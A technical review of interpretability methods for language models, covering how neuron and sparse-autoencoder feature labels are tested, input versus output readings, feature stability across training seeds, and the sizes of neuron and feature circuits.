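The number of groups is hard to interpret as the number of meanings a neuron has. *NeuronScope* gives three labels for one Llama neuron: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a notable institution, and towns anywhere in the world. Each label covers nearly everything in the one before it, so they look more like competing guesses about how broad a single label should be. The third label makes the first two redundant if the neuron is active on every town, and is false if the neuron is active only on some. The method groups descriptions that a language model wrote from the excerpts that activate the neuron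 most, so it can count different descriptions of one pattern as separate patterns.

Higher scores do not settle such cases, because each score depends on the test inputs, and another label may separate the active from the inactive inputs just as well. *DECODE* (2026) points out that SAE features have no known correct labels to check against, and that different metrics can give conflicting results for the same feature's label. High scores also do not guarantee that the units are good. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with partly random features score 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) notes that one label may describe many features, so even an accurate label may not identify its unit.

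### What contrast inputs can rule out

Someone who thinks activating inputs fix a label can reply that these failures come from poor testing. If two labels imply different activations for some input, a researcher can find or write that input and run the model on it.

Templeton and colleagues tested possible labels by hand for a feature that was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program, and settled on "a broad variety of errors in code". The feature was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive on "turn rihgt" in English directions, which ruled out typing errors in general. It wasn't limited to typing errors in code either, because it was also active on a division by zero and on an invalid argument to a function.

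The search for contrasts can also be automatic. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, work with image models, where a unit that responds to cartons may get the label "cat" because cats like to sit in them. For each strongly activating image, they find the most similar image on which the unit's activation is below its average. They represent both images as vectors of length 1, φ(x⁺) for the activating image and φ(x⁻) for its contrast, and calculate

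v = φ(x⁺) − γ⟨φ(x⁺), φ(x⁻)⟩ φ(x⁻)

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which measures how similar the two images are. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the shared content to remove. The method averages v over many pairs, weighting stronger activations more heavily, and chooses the label whose vector is closest to the average.

Suppose "carton" and "cat" are perpendicular directions, and a picture of a cat in a carton has a component of 0.6 along "carton" and 0.8 along "cat". Without a contrast image, the label is "cat". If the contrast image is purely "cat" and γ is 0.5, the subtraction leaves 0.6 of "carton" and 0.4 of "cat", so the label becomes "carton". If the true concept overlaps with the distraction, as "spiderweb" presumably does with "spider", a large γ also removes part of the concept. Bouanani and colleagues report more specific and accurate labels than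 those from earlier methods, including on medical images of skin lesions.

So the reply is right about a large class of rival labels, those that someone has thought of and that disagree about an input someone can produce. Rivals that nobody has proposed remain possible. The code feature could be tracking errors, or code that will cause the computer to print an error message. The published contrasts do not clearly separate these two. Testing a function called "add" that subtracts its arguments would help, since it contains an error but runs without printing an error message.

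Automatic methods also have limits. A search for contrast images can find only those in the collection, and a language model that writes test sentences may miss whole types of case. In EleutherAI's example, a model given the broad label "stop" might write only sentences with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* applies harder tests to features that seem to represent reasoning, including paraphrases that preserve the reasoning but suppress the feature. In the settings it covers, the features can respond to simpler cues that accompany reasoning.

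Some competing labels for a unit cover the same inputs, so no input can distinguish them. For example, "even numbers" and "numbers whose last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8" cover the same numbers but suggest different computations. Other labels give the same account of when a unit is active but different accounts of what its activity does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word should begin with a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences.

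## What a unit responds to and what it does

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes an SAE feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying the feature made the model write about war. A label based only on the activating text would be "business competition", while one based only on the feature's effects would be "war". Given both kinds of evidence, the feature seems to promote "war" in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

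The label "business competition" is an *input reading*, based on the inputs that activate the unit, while "war" is an *output reading*, based on what changes in the model's output when a researcher alters the unit. A *functional reading* describes the mapping from input to output, in this case from business competition to talk of war.

The input and output readings of a feature can differ even when good evidence supports both. This is because the feature's encoder and decoder need not concern the same topic, and later layers also shape its effect on the output. A difference is likely in a language model because the model has to predict the next word, which is seldom the word it has just read.

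The labels "business competition" and "war" are compatible if the first describes only what activates the unit and the second only its effects. They conflict when someone offers either as the unit's single meaning. Such a label has to predict the unit's whole behaviour, so "business competition" would also imply that amplifying the unit makes the model talk more about business. Examining the text that activates the unit cannot test that implication.

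### Labels drawn from effects

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* tests two automatic ways of finding an output reading. One, called VocabProj, uses only the model's weights. A language model ends with an "unembedding" matrix, W_U, which turns the final residual vector into a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. For a feature with direction v, VocabProj calculates

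w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The largest entries of w belong to the tokens that v would promote most if it reached the end of the model unchanged. The other method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random passages with the feature fixed at a high activation, and records the average change in each token's logit. In both cases GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a label.

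The researchers compared these labels with ordinary ones drawn from activating text. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature if the label was right, and five unrelated ones. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and two random features, one at a time, while the model under study continued prompts such as "I think". A judge model then chose which of the three sets of text matched the label, so random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

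For SAE features from the MLP layers of Llama-3.1 8B, labels based on activating text passed the input test 56 per cent of the time and the output test 50 per cent of the time. TokenChange labels, which are based on a feature's effects, passed 25 per cent and 53 per cent of the time, respectively. In most other settings, labels based on activating text also did better on the input test and labels based on effects did better on the output test, though for GPT-2 some of the output differences were too small to be meaningful. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually worked best. For Gemma-2-2B, it improved both scores by 6 to 10 points over the best single method.

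Neither test is strict. The input test includes no near-miss sentences, so a label that is far too broad can pass. The output test only requires the label to fit the feature's text better than it fits text from two random features.

The researchers also read pairs of labels for 100 features in Gemma-2-2B, one from activating text and one from VocabProj. In 41 per cent of pairs the two labels were similar. In 23 per cent the VocabProj label was a broader version of the other, and in another 23 per cent the labels described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 per cent had no clear relation. In one such pair, the activating text suggested notable places and organisations, while the promoted tokens suggested self-reflection and purpose. The comparison covered only labels that had passed both tests, which may have favoured features whose two labels agree.

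A feature can have an output reading before it has an input reading. Some SAE features are called "dead" because no text in a corpus activates them, so there is no basis for an input reading. The researchers used output-based labels and tokens to write about 1,600 prompts for each of a sample of these features. The prompts activated 62 per cent of the sampled features in the residual stream and 9 per cent of those in MLP layers. A feature counted as activated if a single prompt activated it, so the result shows that such features can be active but not that their labels are right. Labels built from lists of tokens also cannot easily describe a feature that tracks something other than words, such as position in the text.

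### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* proposes that most features are informative on one side only. It calls a feature an *input feature* if it mainly captures patterns in the input, and an *output feature* if it has an understandable effect on the output. Both definitions start from ℓ, the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder column promotes most according to the same projection that VocabProj uses. If T is the set of tokens on which the feature is most active, the input score is the share of T that also appears in ℓ:

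S_in = |T ∩ ℓ| / |T|

For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They take the token from ℓ that ranks highest among the model's predictions, with rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of |V| tokens, and calculate

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

S_out = P(amplified) − P(normal)

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B is active on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it moderately had little effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly. A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced fluent text about a girl whose hair was a mess.

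The researchers scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third tended to have the reverse. Those in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both.

A feature on either side of this division can have both an input reading and an output reading. The "primary" feature makes the model continue as if it had just read "primary", but its output score is low because "school" is not among the tokens in ℓ. The feature for business competition has a clear input reading, but its input score would probably be near zero because the words that activate it are not the words it promotes. Few features score high on both measures, because a feature would have to respond to and promote tokens from the same short list, and text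 rarely repeats a word immediately. The exceptions mostly promote a word that commonly goes with the one they respond to. For example, one has "contact" at the top of its list and produced "lenses", which appears lower on the list.

Output readings are more useful than input readings for steering, where an experimenter amplifies a feature to push the text towards a concept. In the researchers' own runs on Gemma-2-9B, discarding features with output scores below 0.1 raised a combined rating for relevance, fluency and following instructions from 0.29 to 0.55 in layer 20, and from 0.39 to 0.47 in layer 31. The paper's abstract reports a two- to threefold improvement, but the baseline there is a set of lower scores that the benchmark's developers had published earlier. Liu and colleagues found no such gain on Gemma-2-2B, but they used a different judge model and a different rule for choosing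 the amplification strength, so the results do not conflict directly.

### Both ends of 250 features

Liu and colleagues wrote an input, an output and a functional reading for each of 250 features in Gemma-2-2B, 50 from each of five layers. Their system, DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), is a language-model agent that proposes the three readings, scores them and revises those that fail. The input score is the strict one with near-miss prompts. For the output score, the agent amplifies the feature in text where it is already active, and keeps up to 30 tokens whose logits rise most and 30 whose logits fall most. A judge model decides which of these tokens the output reading covers, and then

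output score = (rise of covered tokens − fall of covered tokens) / (total rise)

Suppose that amplifying the hypothetical cat component raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1.5. The reading "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely", so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. The broader reading "words that describe animals" also covers "fierce", which the component suppresses, so it scores (5 − 1.5)/6, or 0.58. Both readings would pass the threshold of 0.5.

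The functional score is a rating from 1 to 5. A judge model reads the evidence from both ends and decides how well it supports the proposed connection, and a rating of 4 or more passes. Only 20 of the 250 features passed all three tests at first, and 200 did after revision. In 215 cases the input and output readings both passed, and Liu and colleagues sorted these by how the two are related:

- *Equivalent* (29.3 per cent): both readings express the same core concept. One feature is active on construction materials and promotes "mortar", "limestone" and "blocks".
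- *Shift* (63.7 per cent): the readings express different concepts with an identifiable link. The feature that leads from tourism to Malibu belongs here, as does one that is active on trucks and promotes "load", "freight" and "sleeper".
- *Break* (7.0 per cent): both readings are supported, but the evidence establishes no link between them. One feature is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

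The input and output meanings were not equivalent in 70.7 per cent of these cases. For most of the features, a label based only on the text that activates the feature would have misdescribed what it does.

The exact share depends on how different two concepts can be and still count as the same. Liu and colleagues class a feature that responds to legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" as a Shift, though it seems about as close to equivalence as the one that responds to construction materials and promotes mortar. Two of the researchers independently classified 40 features and agreed on 70 per cent of them. A second judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same pass-or-fail verdict as the original judge for 87 per cent of output readings and 80 per cent of functional readings.

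The split between Shift and Break is less secure than the overall finding of non-equivalence. The agent revised its readings partly to raise the functional score, so it kept searching for a link where none was obvious. The model that assigned the classes also received the functional score and the reasons for it. The percentages imply 15 Break features, the same number as passed at both ends but not on all three tests, so the model may largely have repeated the earlier judgment.

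That judgment concerns whether a link is plausible. The two researchers' plausibility ratings led to the same pass decision as the judge model's in 95 and 92.5 per cent of cases, so the model's standard resembles a human one. But people, too, are good at finding connections between two lists of words. One feature is active on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", and the functional reading is that isolation evokes strongly negative feelings. That is plausible, but the feature could equally have come to promote harsh words for a reason unrelated to isolation. Pairing one feature's input reading with another's output reading, and counting how often the judge still approved a link, would give some idea of how often it approves links that are not real.

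### One feature removed in many contexts

A functional reading is most useful when a unit's effect changes with the context, since no fixed list of promoted words will then be right everywhere. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much the effects vary. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, ablates the same feature in up to 64 contexts and compares the resulting changes in the logits. For feature j in context c, the effect is

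Δ_j(c) = φ_c(ĥ_j) − φ_c(h̄)

Here h̄ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activation, and ĥ_j is the same reconstruction with feature j set to zero. The function φ_c is the rest of the model, which turns either vector into logits with the prompt held fixed. The effect is a list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. A negative number means the token's logit fell when the feature was set to zero, so the feature had been raising it. Because both terms use the reconstruction, the autoencoder's errors do not count as effects of the feature.

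At the point of the intervention, the change is always

ĥ_j − h̄ = −a_j d_j

where a_j is the feature's activation and d_j is its decoder column. The size of this change varies with the activation, but its direction is fixed. If the effects on the logits point in different directions, the later layers must have caused the difference.

To compare directions, Hoang and colleagues scale each of the n effects to length 1, giving vectors v₁ to vₙ, and average the dot products of all pairs:

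C = (1 / n(n−1)) Σ_{i≠k} ⟨v_i, v_k⟩

C is 1 if every effect has the same direction. It is 0 if the effects are mutually perpendicular, and close to 0 if half of them point one way and half the opposite way. A feature with C of at least 0.8 counts as a *ray*, meaning that removing it has nearly the same effect everywhere. The method then checks the remaining features for other patterns, such as opposite directions along one axis, a few distinct clusters, or variation in only a small number of dimensions. An effect is *diffuse* if it spreads over many dimensions, and *undefined* if it meets none of the patterns' criteria.

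All the features come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, but from three types of autoencoder with about 65,000 features each. One is a ReLU autoencoder, one is the TopK kind that keeps only the largest activations, and the third, Matryoshka Batch TopK, trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one. Hoang and colleagues chose the features with five tasks:

- *Literal Sequence Copying* shows a random series of words, repeats part of it, and asks for the word that came next the first time.
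- *Word Content* defines arbitrary labels in the prompt. For example, a list that contains "produce" and "smell" has the label "find".
- *PrOntoQA* states rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and asks the model to apply them.
- *Token Translation* gives some translated words and asks for another.
- *RAVEL* asks which country a city is in.

RAVEL depends on facts that the model learned in training. Hoang and colleagues call the features they found with it *value-like* because they are tied to fairly stable information. A feature for Paris could matter in the same way whether the prompt is about French government or tourism. The first three tasks depend on information in the prompt, and translation depends on both the prompt and learned facts. Features selected from these four tasks are *pointer-like*. In programming, a pointer gives the location of data rather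 than the data itself. A pointer-like feature supports one operation, such as copying, on whatever the context supplies.

The researchers selected the two groups by different methods. For the value-like group, they searched for the features needed to change the model's answer from one country to another without changing facts such as the city's language. For the pointer-like group, they kept features that were active on at least 90 per cent of a task's examples, consistently across different prompts. No feature was in both groups.

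Frequent activity does not show that a feature affects the model's output, so Hoang and colleagues ablated all the features in each pointer-like set together. In all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, this reduced accuracy more than ablating control sets of the same size and similar activity. Removing the nine TopK features for Word Content reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing control sets left it at 93.6 per cent on average. For copying with the ReLU autoencoder, accuracy fell by only 4.3 points. These results do not show that every feature in a set matters.

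The table gives the share of features in each class of effect. It excludes value-like features with too few usable contexts. The pointer-like row combines all three autoencoders and counts a feature once per task for which it was selected.

| Features | Number | Undefined | Diffuse | Few dimensions | Axis or clusters | Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like | 239 | 66.5% | 31.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 1.3% |
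| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 61.7% | 24.1% | 14.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 37.8% | 23.7% | 36.3% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 43.4% | 25.8% | 30.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features and three of the 239 pointer-like cases are rays. The groups differ mainly in how often the variation is confined to a few dimensions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" feature might favour "Japan" in one sentence and "Spanish" in another, depending on what the grammar allows. This would give several related directions. For copying, by contrast, the possible answers are unrelated words.

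The large undefined shares limit what can be concluded from these figures. An undefined effect is one the method could not classify, and it may still have a pattern. The threshold for a ray is also high, so a feature whose effects have an average similarity of 0.6 would not qualify, although they have a good deal in common. Because every effect is scaled to the same length, contexts where the feature hardly matters influence the result as much as those where it matters greatly. There is strong evidence that a single reusable direction is rare in this layer of this model, but weaker evidence about what usually takes its place.

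### Fixed outputs and fixed operations

A fixed output label, such as "promotes the word 'apple'", implies that the feature supports the same words wherever it is active. If the feature supports "apple" in one copying prompt and "car" in another, the label is false. But a diffuse set of effects does not refute every such label, because the comparison covers the whole vocabulary and a label names only a few words. Removing a "France" feature could lower the logit of "France" every time while thousands of other logits change unpredictably, so refuting the label requires checking the words it names.

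The functional label "copy what followed earlier" still fits when the feature's effects vary, because it predicts that variation. If the label is correct, removing the feature will lower the logit of "apple" where "apple" is the word to be copied, and the logit of "car" where "car" is. These two effects have different directions but follow from one rule. Whether a unit's effects are consistent therefore depends on whether the researcher looks for the same words or the same operation.

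Diffuse effects do not confirm the functional label either, because a feature with no coherent function could also produce them. Their shape does not show whether the word due to be copied is the one whose logit falls. The rule must also be specific enough to fail. "Affects the output in a way that depends on the context" fits any set of effects and so gives almost no information about the feature, whereas "copy what followed earlier" would be wrong if removing the feature lowered the logits of other words just as much.

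Even if the copying label is right, the feature cannot do the copying alone. Its activation is a single number and its decoder column never changes, so in practice it cannot specify which word to copy. Other components must supply that information, and the argument that a unit's role in a circuit fixes its meaning starts from this dependence.

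## Which units there are to label

An SAE feature becomes a candidate for a label only when a researcher trains an autoencoder with a particular size, sparsity penalty and random starting weights. A different autoencoder would produce different candidates from the same language model, and the model's activations do not always determine which set is right.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and its activation on some input is (3, 1). In the standard basis, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the coefficients are 3 and 1. If a researcher turns both directions clockwise by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), and the coefficients become

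(3 − 1)/√2 = 1.41 and (3 + 1)/√2 = 2.83

Both descriptions reconstruct (3, 1) exactly, so their reconstruction error is the same. Their sparsity penalties differ because the penalty depends on the sum of the coefficients, which is 4 in the standard basis and 4.24 in the rotated one. But for the activation (2, 2), the sum is still 4 in the standard basis and only 2.83 in the rotated basis, where a single direction is enough.

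Which basis looks sparser therefore depends on the data. If every activation were either (3, 1) or (2, 2), the standard basis would have the lower average penalty only if more than about 83 per cent of them were (3, 1). If the activations were spread evenly in all directions, every rotation would have the same average penalty, and the random starting weights would determine which one the autoencoder learned. The labels would change with the basis too. If the standard directions stood for medicine and law, one rotated direction would stand for medicine as opposed to law, and the other for the two together.

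### Features that change with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Features have no natural order, so they used an algorithm to pair each feature in one run with a feature in the other, making the average cosine similarity of the pairs as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

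A direction turned by 45 degrees has a similarity of 0.71 with the original, so the rotated directions above would just pass. (In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions almost never come that close.) Even so, two training runs of an autoencoder with 131,000 features, on activations from an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, two runs with about 33,000 features each shared 42 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a run's features appeared in no other run.

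The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training. It was also higher between ReLU autoencoders trained with the usual sparsity penalty than between TopK autoencoders.

Features that recurred in more runs had better labels on average, but some that appeared in only one run also had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The feature it was matched with in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words.

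The Supreme Court label can still be accurate even though another run lacks the feature, because the direction exists in the model's activations and citations of that kind still activate the feature. But the lack of a matching feature in the other run is evidence against the idea that a dictionary lists the features the model itself uses. Paulo and Belrose recommend viewing a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as an exhaustive list.

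### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which features fail to recur. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. For each feature in one run, they calculated

reappearance rate = (other runs with a feature of similarity 0.7 or more) / 95

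The average rate was about 0.75. About 52 per cent of the features were stable (a rate of at least 0.95) and 10 per cent were unstable (a rate of at most 0.05).

The two results are compatible, even though these figures are much higher than 30 per cent. The model and dictionaries were both much smaller than in the Llama experiment, and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller models and with smaller dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only decoder directions, whereas the Llama experiment required the encoders to agree too.

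The unstable features had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions of the next token. The researchers removed random groups of stable features, and groups of unstable features four times as large because unstable features are active less often. Removing the smaller, stable groups still did much more damage to both. The labels also differed, with "substring" appearing in 39 per cent of those for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, and "phrase" in 4 and 32 per cent respectively. Given only the label, GPT-5 correctly classified a feature as stable or unstable 88 per cent of the time.

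Unstable features rarely recur individually, but their directions occupy a similar region of activation space in each run. The main dimensions of that region in one run also accurately describe the unstable features of other runs. A classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable features by their directions worked almost as well on other runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with an artificial dataset. They constructed 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane, and made each activation the sum of eight features. Autoencoders with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders had found the plane but divided it up differently, much as the standard and rotated bases do. The 20 features were real by construction, so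 a feature that fails to recur may still correspond to something in the data.

This partly answers the objection that features are artefacts because they change with the seed. Half of the features in the GPT-2 experiment hardly change, the ones that change contribute little, and much of the change may come from different choices of axes within the same region. But researchers label individual features, not regions. If the axes within a region are arbitrary, so are their labels, and it would be safer to describe the region as a whole.

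The evidence for shared regions also has limits. In the GPT-2 autoencoders, the unstable features effectively occupied 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. A random subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions would capture about 60 per cent of a typical vector's squared length, so some agreement between runs would occur by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that the artificial data show one possible cause of instability, and that real models may have others.

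### Random models and random autoencoders

A control with a random network can test whether a good label is evidence of something the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and still got plausible labels from the automatic methods. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, but it still turns different words into different vectors, so a feature can track a particular word and receive an accurate label.

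Gerasimov and colleagues ran their own version with a randomly initialised GPT-2. Labels for its features could again score highly, but few of the features recurred across seeds, far fewer than with the trained model. The stability test therefore detected a difference between the two models that label scores could miss.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. They froze part of each autoencoder at random values, and the features still scored almost as well as those of fully trained ones. If the frozen part is the decoder, each seed gives different random directions, so a stability test should reject these features even though their labels score well.

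These controls show that a high label score is weak evidence that training gave the model this feature as a unit. The label may still be correct, because it can accurately describe when a feature is active even if the feature comes from a random network. Stability is better evidence, but it shows only that the data and the training method repeatedly lead to the same feature. A different training method or dictionary size may repeatedly lead to a different feature.

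### Splitting, absorption and composition

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units cannot be divided into smaller ones). Some researchers had suggested that a large enough autoencoder might find such a set.

One reason for doubt is *feature splitting*, in which a feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower features in a larger one. For example, one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. The three features could be a more detailed description of the same thing. Whether to label one feature or three would then be a matter of convenience.

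Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries add only detail. In a method they call *stitching*, they insert a feature from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature has added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary probably already covered that information, which is now included twice, and they can swap the new feature for the old ones it resembles. Testing every combination would take too long, so in most of the work they sorted features by their similarity to those in the smaller dictionary.

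They applied this to eight autoencoders for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Gemma-2-2B. Some features in the larger dictionaries were close to features in the smaller ones, while others were new, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

Some features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in a smaller one. This is the reverse of splitting, and Leask and colleagues explain it with coloured shapes. Suppose the data contain three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can represent them with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger autoencoder can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

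Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, and a blue square activates each with strength 2. Two separate features would have activations that sum to 4, while a single "blue square" feature would have an activation of 2.83. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined feature even if the language model represents colour and shape separately, and the larger dictionary has no unit to label "blue".

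The penalty can also keep a general feature inactive where it should apply. This is called *absorption*, and Paulo and Belrose describe a case from 2024 work by Chanin and colleagues. A dictionary may contain a general feature for words that start with L and a specific feature for the word "lion". Activating both on "lion" increases the penalty, so the decoder column of the "lion" feature can include part of the "starts with L" direction while the general feature stays inactive. A researcher who tests the label "starts with L" would then record an error on "lion". The language model may still represent the first letter of "lion" correctly, in which case the error comes from the autoencoder.

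Leask and colleagues break features into parts with a *meta-SAE*, an autoencoder trained on the decoder columns of another autoencoder. It approximates each column by combining a few directions that it learns. A feature for Einstein, for example, breaks down into directions that include ones for scientists, Germany and famous people. These directions resemble features from smaller autoencoders, which supports the view that the features of larger autoencoders combine simpler ones.

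However, a successful decomposition does not show that the language model uses the parts, because any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors, as (3, 1) can in both bases. The model may have built the Einstein direction from the three concepts, or later layers may use the direction as a whole. A direction containing only science, Germany and fame could not help the model distinguish Einstein from Max Planck. To show which description matches the model's computation, researchers would have to intervene, for example by removing the "Germany" part and checking whether the model loses only information about Einstein's connection to Germany.

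Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task. This is reasonable for someone who wants a useful tool, but it means a label such as "blue square" partly reflects the researcher's choice of dictionary size.

### The case for neurons

Neurons are part of the language model, so they do not depend on a second network with its own seed and size. They also form a *privileged basis*, meaning that the network's computation depends on these particular axes. For example, applying ReLU to the vector (1, −1) in the standard basis replaces the negative number with zero and gives (1, 0). If the axes are rotated 45 degrees clockwise, the same vector has coefficients 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the result is still (1, −1).

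Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons underestimated neurons because they measured the MLP's output instead of the neurons' activations. The MLP's second weight matrix mixes the neurons together to produce that output, whose coordinates are not a privileged basis. Using the neurons' activations made circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

The method for choosing neurons also mattered. To find a circuit, a researcher needs an estimate of each unit's effect on the metric m, such as the score for "are" minus the score for "is". For an input x and a contrasting input x′, the estimate has the form

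score = [v(x) − v(x′)] × ∂m/∂v

where v is the unit's activation and ∂m/∂v is how fast the metric changes with it. That rate may vary between x′ and x, so a method called integrated gradients averages it over several intermediate points. RelP instead calculates it once, in a simplified copy of the model that treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP produced the nearly perfect circuit of about 200 neurons and closed the gap between neurons and SAE features from MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues used RelP only to select the neurons and evaluated the circuits on the original model.

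They also traced how an instruction-tuned version of Llama answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For that question, their method found 257 important neurons, and they picked 23 with meaningful labels. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except the one labelled "state". A single neuron from the "say a capital" group could change the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

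This is good evidence that individual neurons can have strong, understandable effects. It doesn't show that a typical neuron has one meaning, since the researchers selected neurons partly for their labels. A small circuit can also consist of polysemantic neurons that do other things on other text.

Even in the neuron basis, researchers have some choice about what counts as one unit. Llama's MLPs multiply two signals, so a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Arora and colleagues label the two directions separately. One neuron has its strongest positive activations on the English word "it" and its strongest negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A researcher could treat this neuron as one unit that responds to singular nouns and pronouns, as Arora and colleagues suggest, or as two units that happen to share a coordinate.

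### Why feature circuits can look smaller

A result in Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) seems to favour SAE features. Across six tasks, including addition, logic and multiple-choice science questions, the average circuit in Gemma-2-2B contained 226 features or 2,242 neurons, and ablating either set had a similar effect on the model.

They built each circuit in two steps. For every example of a task, they took the 10 per cent of units with the highest scores, and then they kept the units that appeared for at least half of the examples. To measure how far the examples relied on the same units, they calculated

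reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

where Cᵢ is the set of units for example i and S is the circuit for the whole task. They also measured a *specificity gap*, which is the fall in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average fall from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. Both measures depend heavily on the kind of unit, as these results for Gemma-2-2B show:

| Kind of unit | Number in the model | Average reuse | Specificity gap |
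|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 234 | 91% or more on every task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 425,984 | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The tenfold difference in size may come largely from how Li and Subramani counted. They took the top 10 per cent of all neurons, about 24,000 per example, but the top 10 per cent of only those features with a score, because most features have the same activation on an input and its contrast. Between 10,700 and 31,100 features per example had a score, so the top 10 per cent contained about 1,100 to 3,100. The neuron sets were therefore about 8 to 22 times larger before the researchers compared any effects.

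The similar effects show that the smaller set of features was enough to damage performance, but not that 2,242 neurons were necessary, since fewer neurons might have done the same damage. A fairer comparison would shrink both kinds of circuit until their effects began to weaken.

The attribution method may also explain part of the difference. Li and Subramani's sizes come from a form of integrated gradients, and Arora and colleagues also found an advantage for SAE features with this kind of method. In five models, including Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits chosen with integrated gradients had little in common with those chosen with RelP. On average, only 16 per cent of the units that appeared in at least one of the two circuits appeared in both.

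The choice of model and dictionary size probably matters less. Arora and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B, which is smaller than Llama 3.1 8B and may have less specialised neurons. Its neurons still came close to SAE features, and it made little difference whether the dictionary had 16,000 or 65,000 features. Li and Subramani used 16,000 features per layer for their main comparison. They repeated some tests with 65,000, but those tests measured reuse and the effects of ablation, not circuit size.

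The autoencoder's position may matter more than its size. Li and Subramani took their features from the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many earlier neurons and attention heads, so one feature may replace many neurons. The tasks also differed, and agreement in short template sentences probably requires less of the model than a science question does.

These results do not establish that either neurons or SAE features are the correct units. Larger components recur reliably, but they are not obviously the correct units either. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLPs. Ablating such a component can harm many tasks, so finding it in a circuit is little help in explaining how the model performs any one of them.

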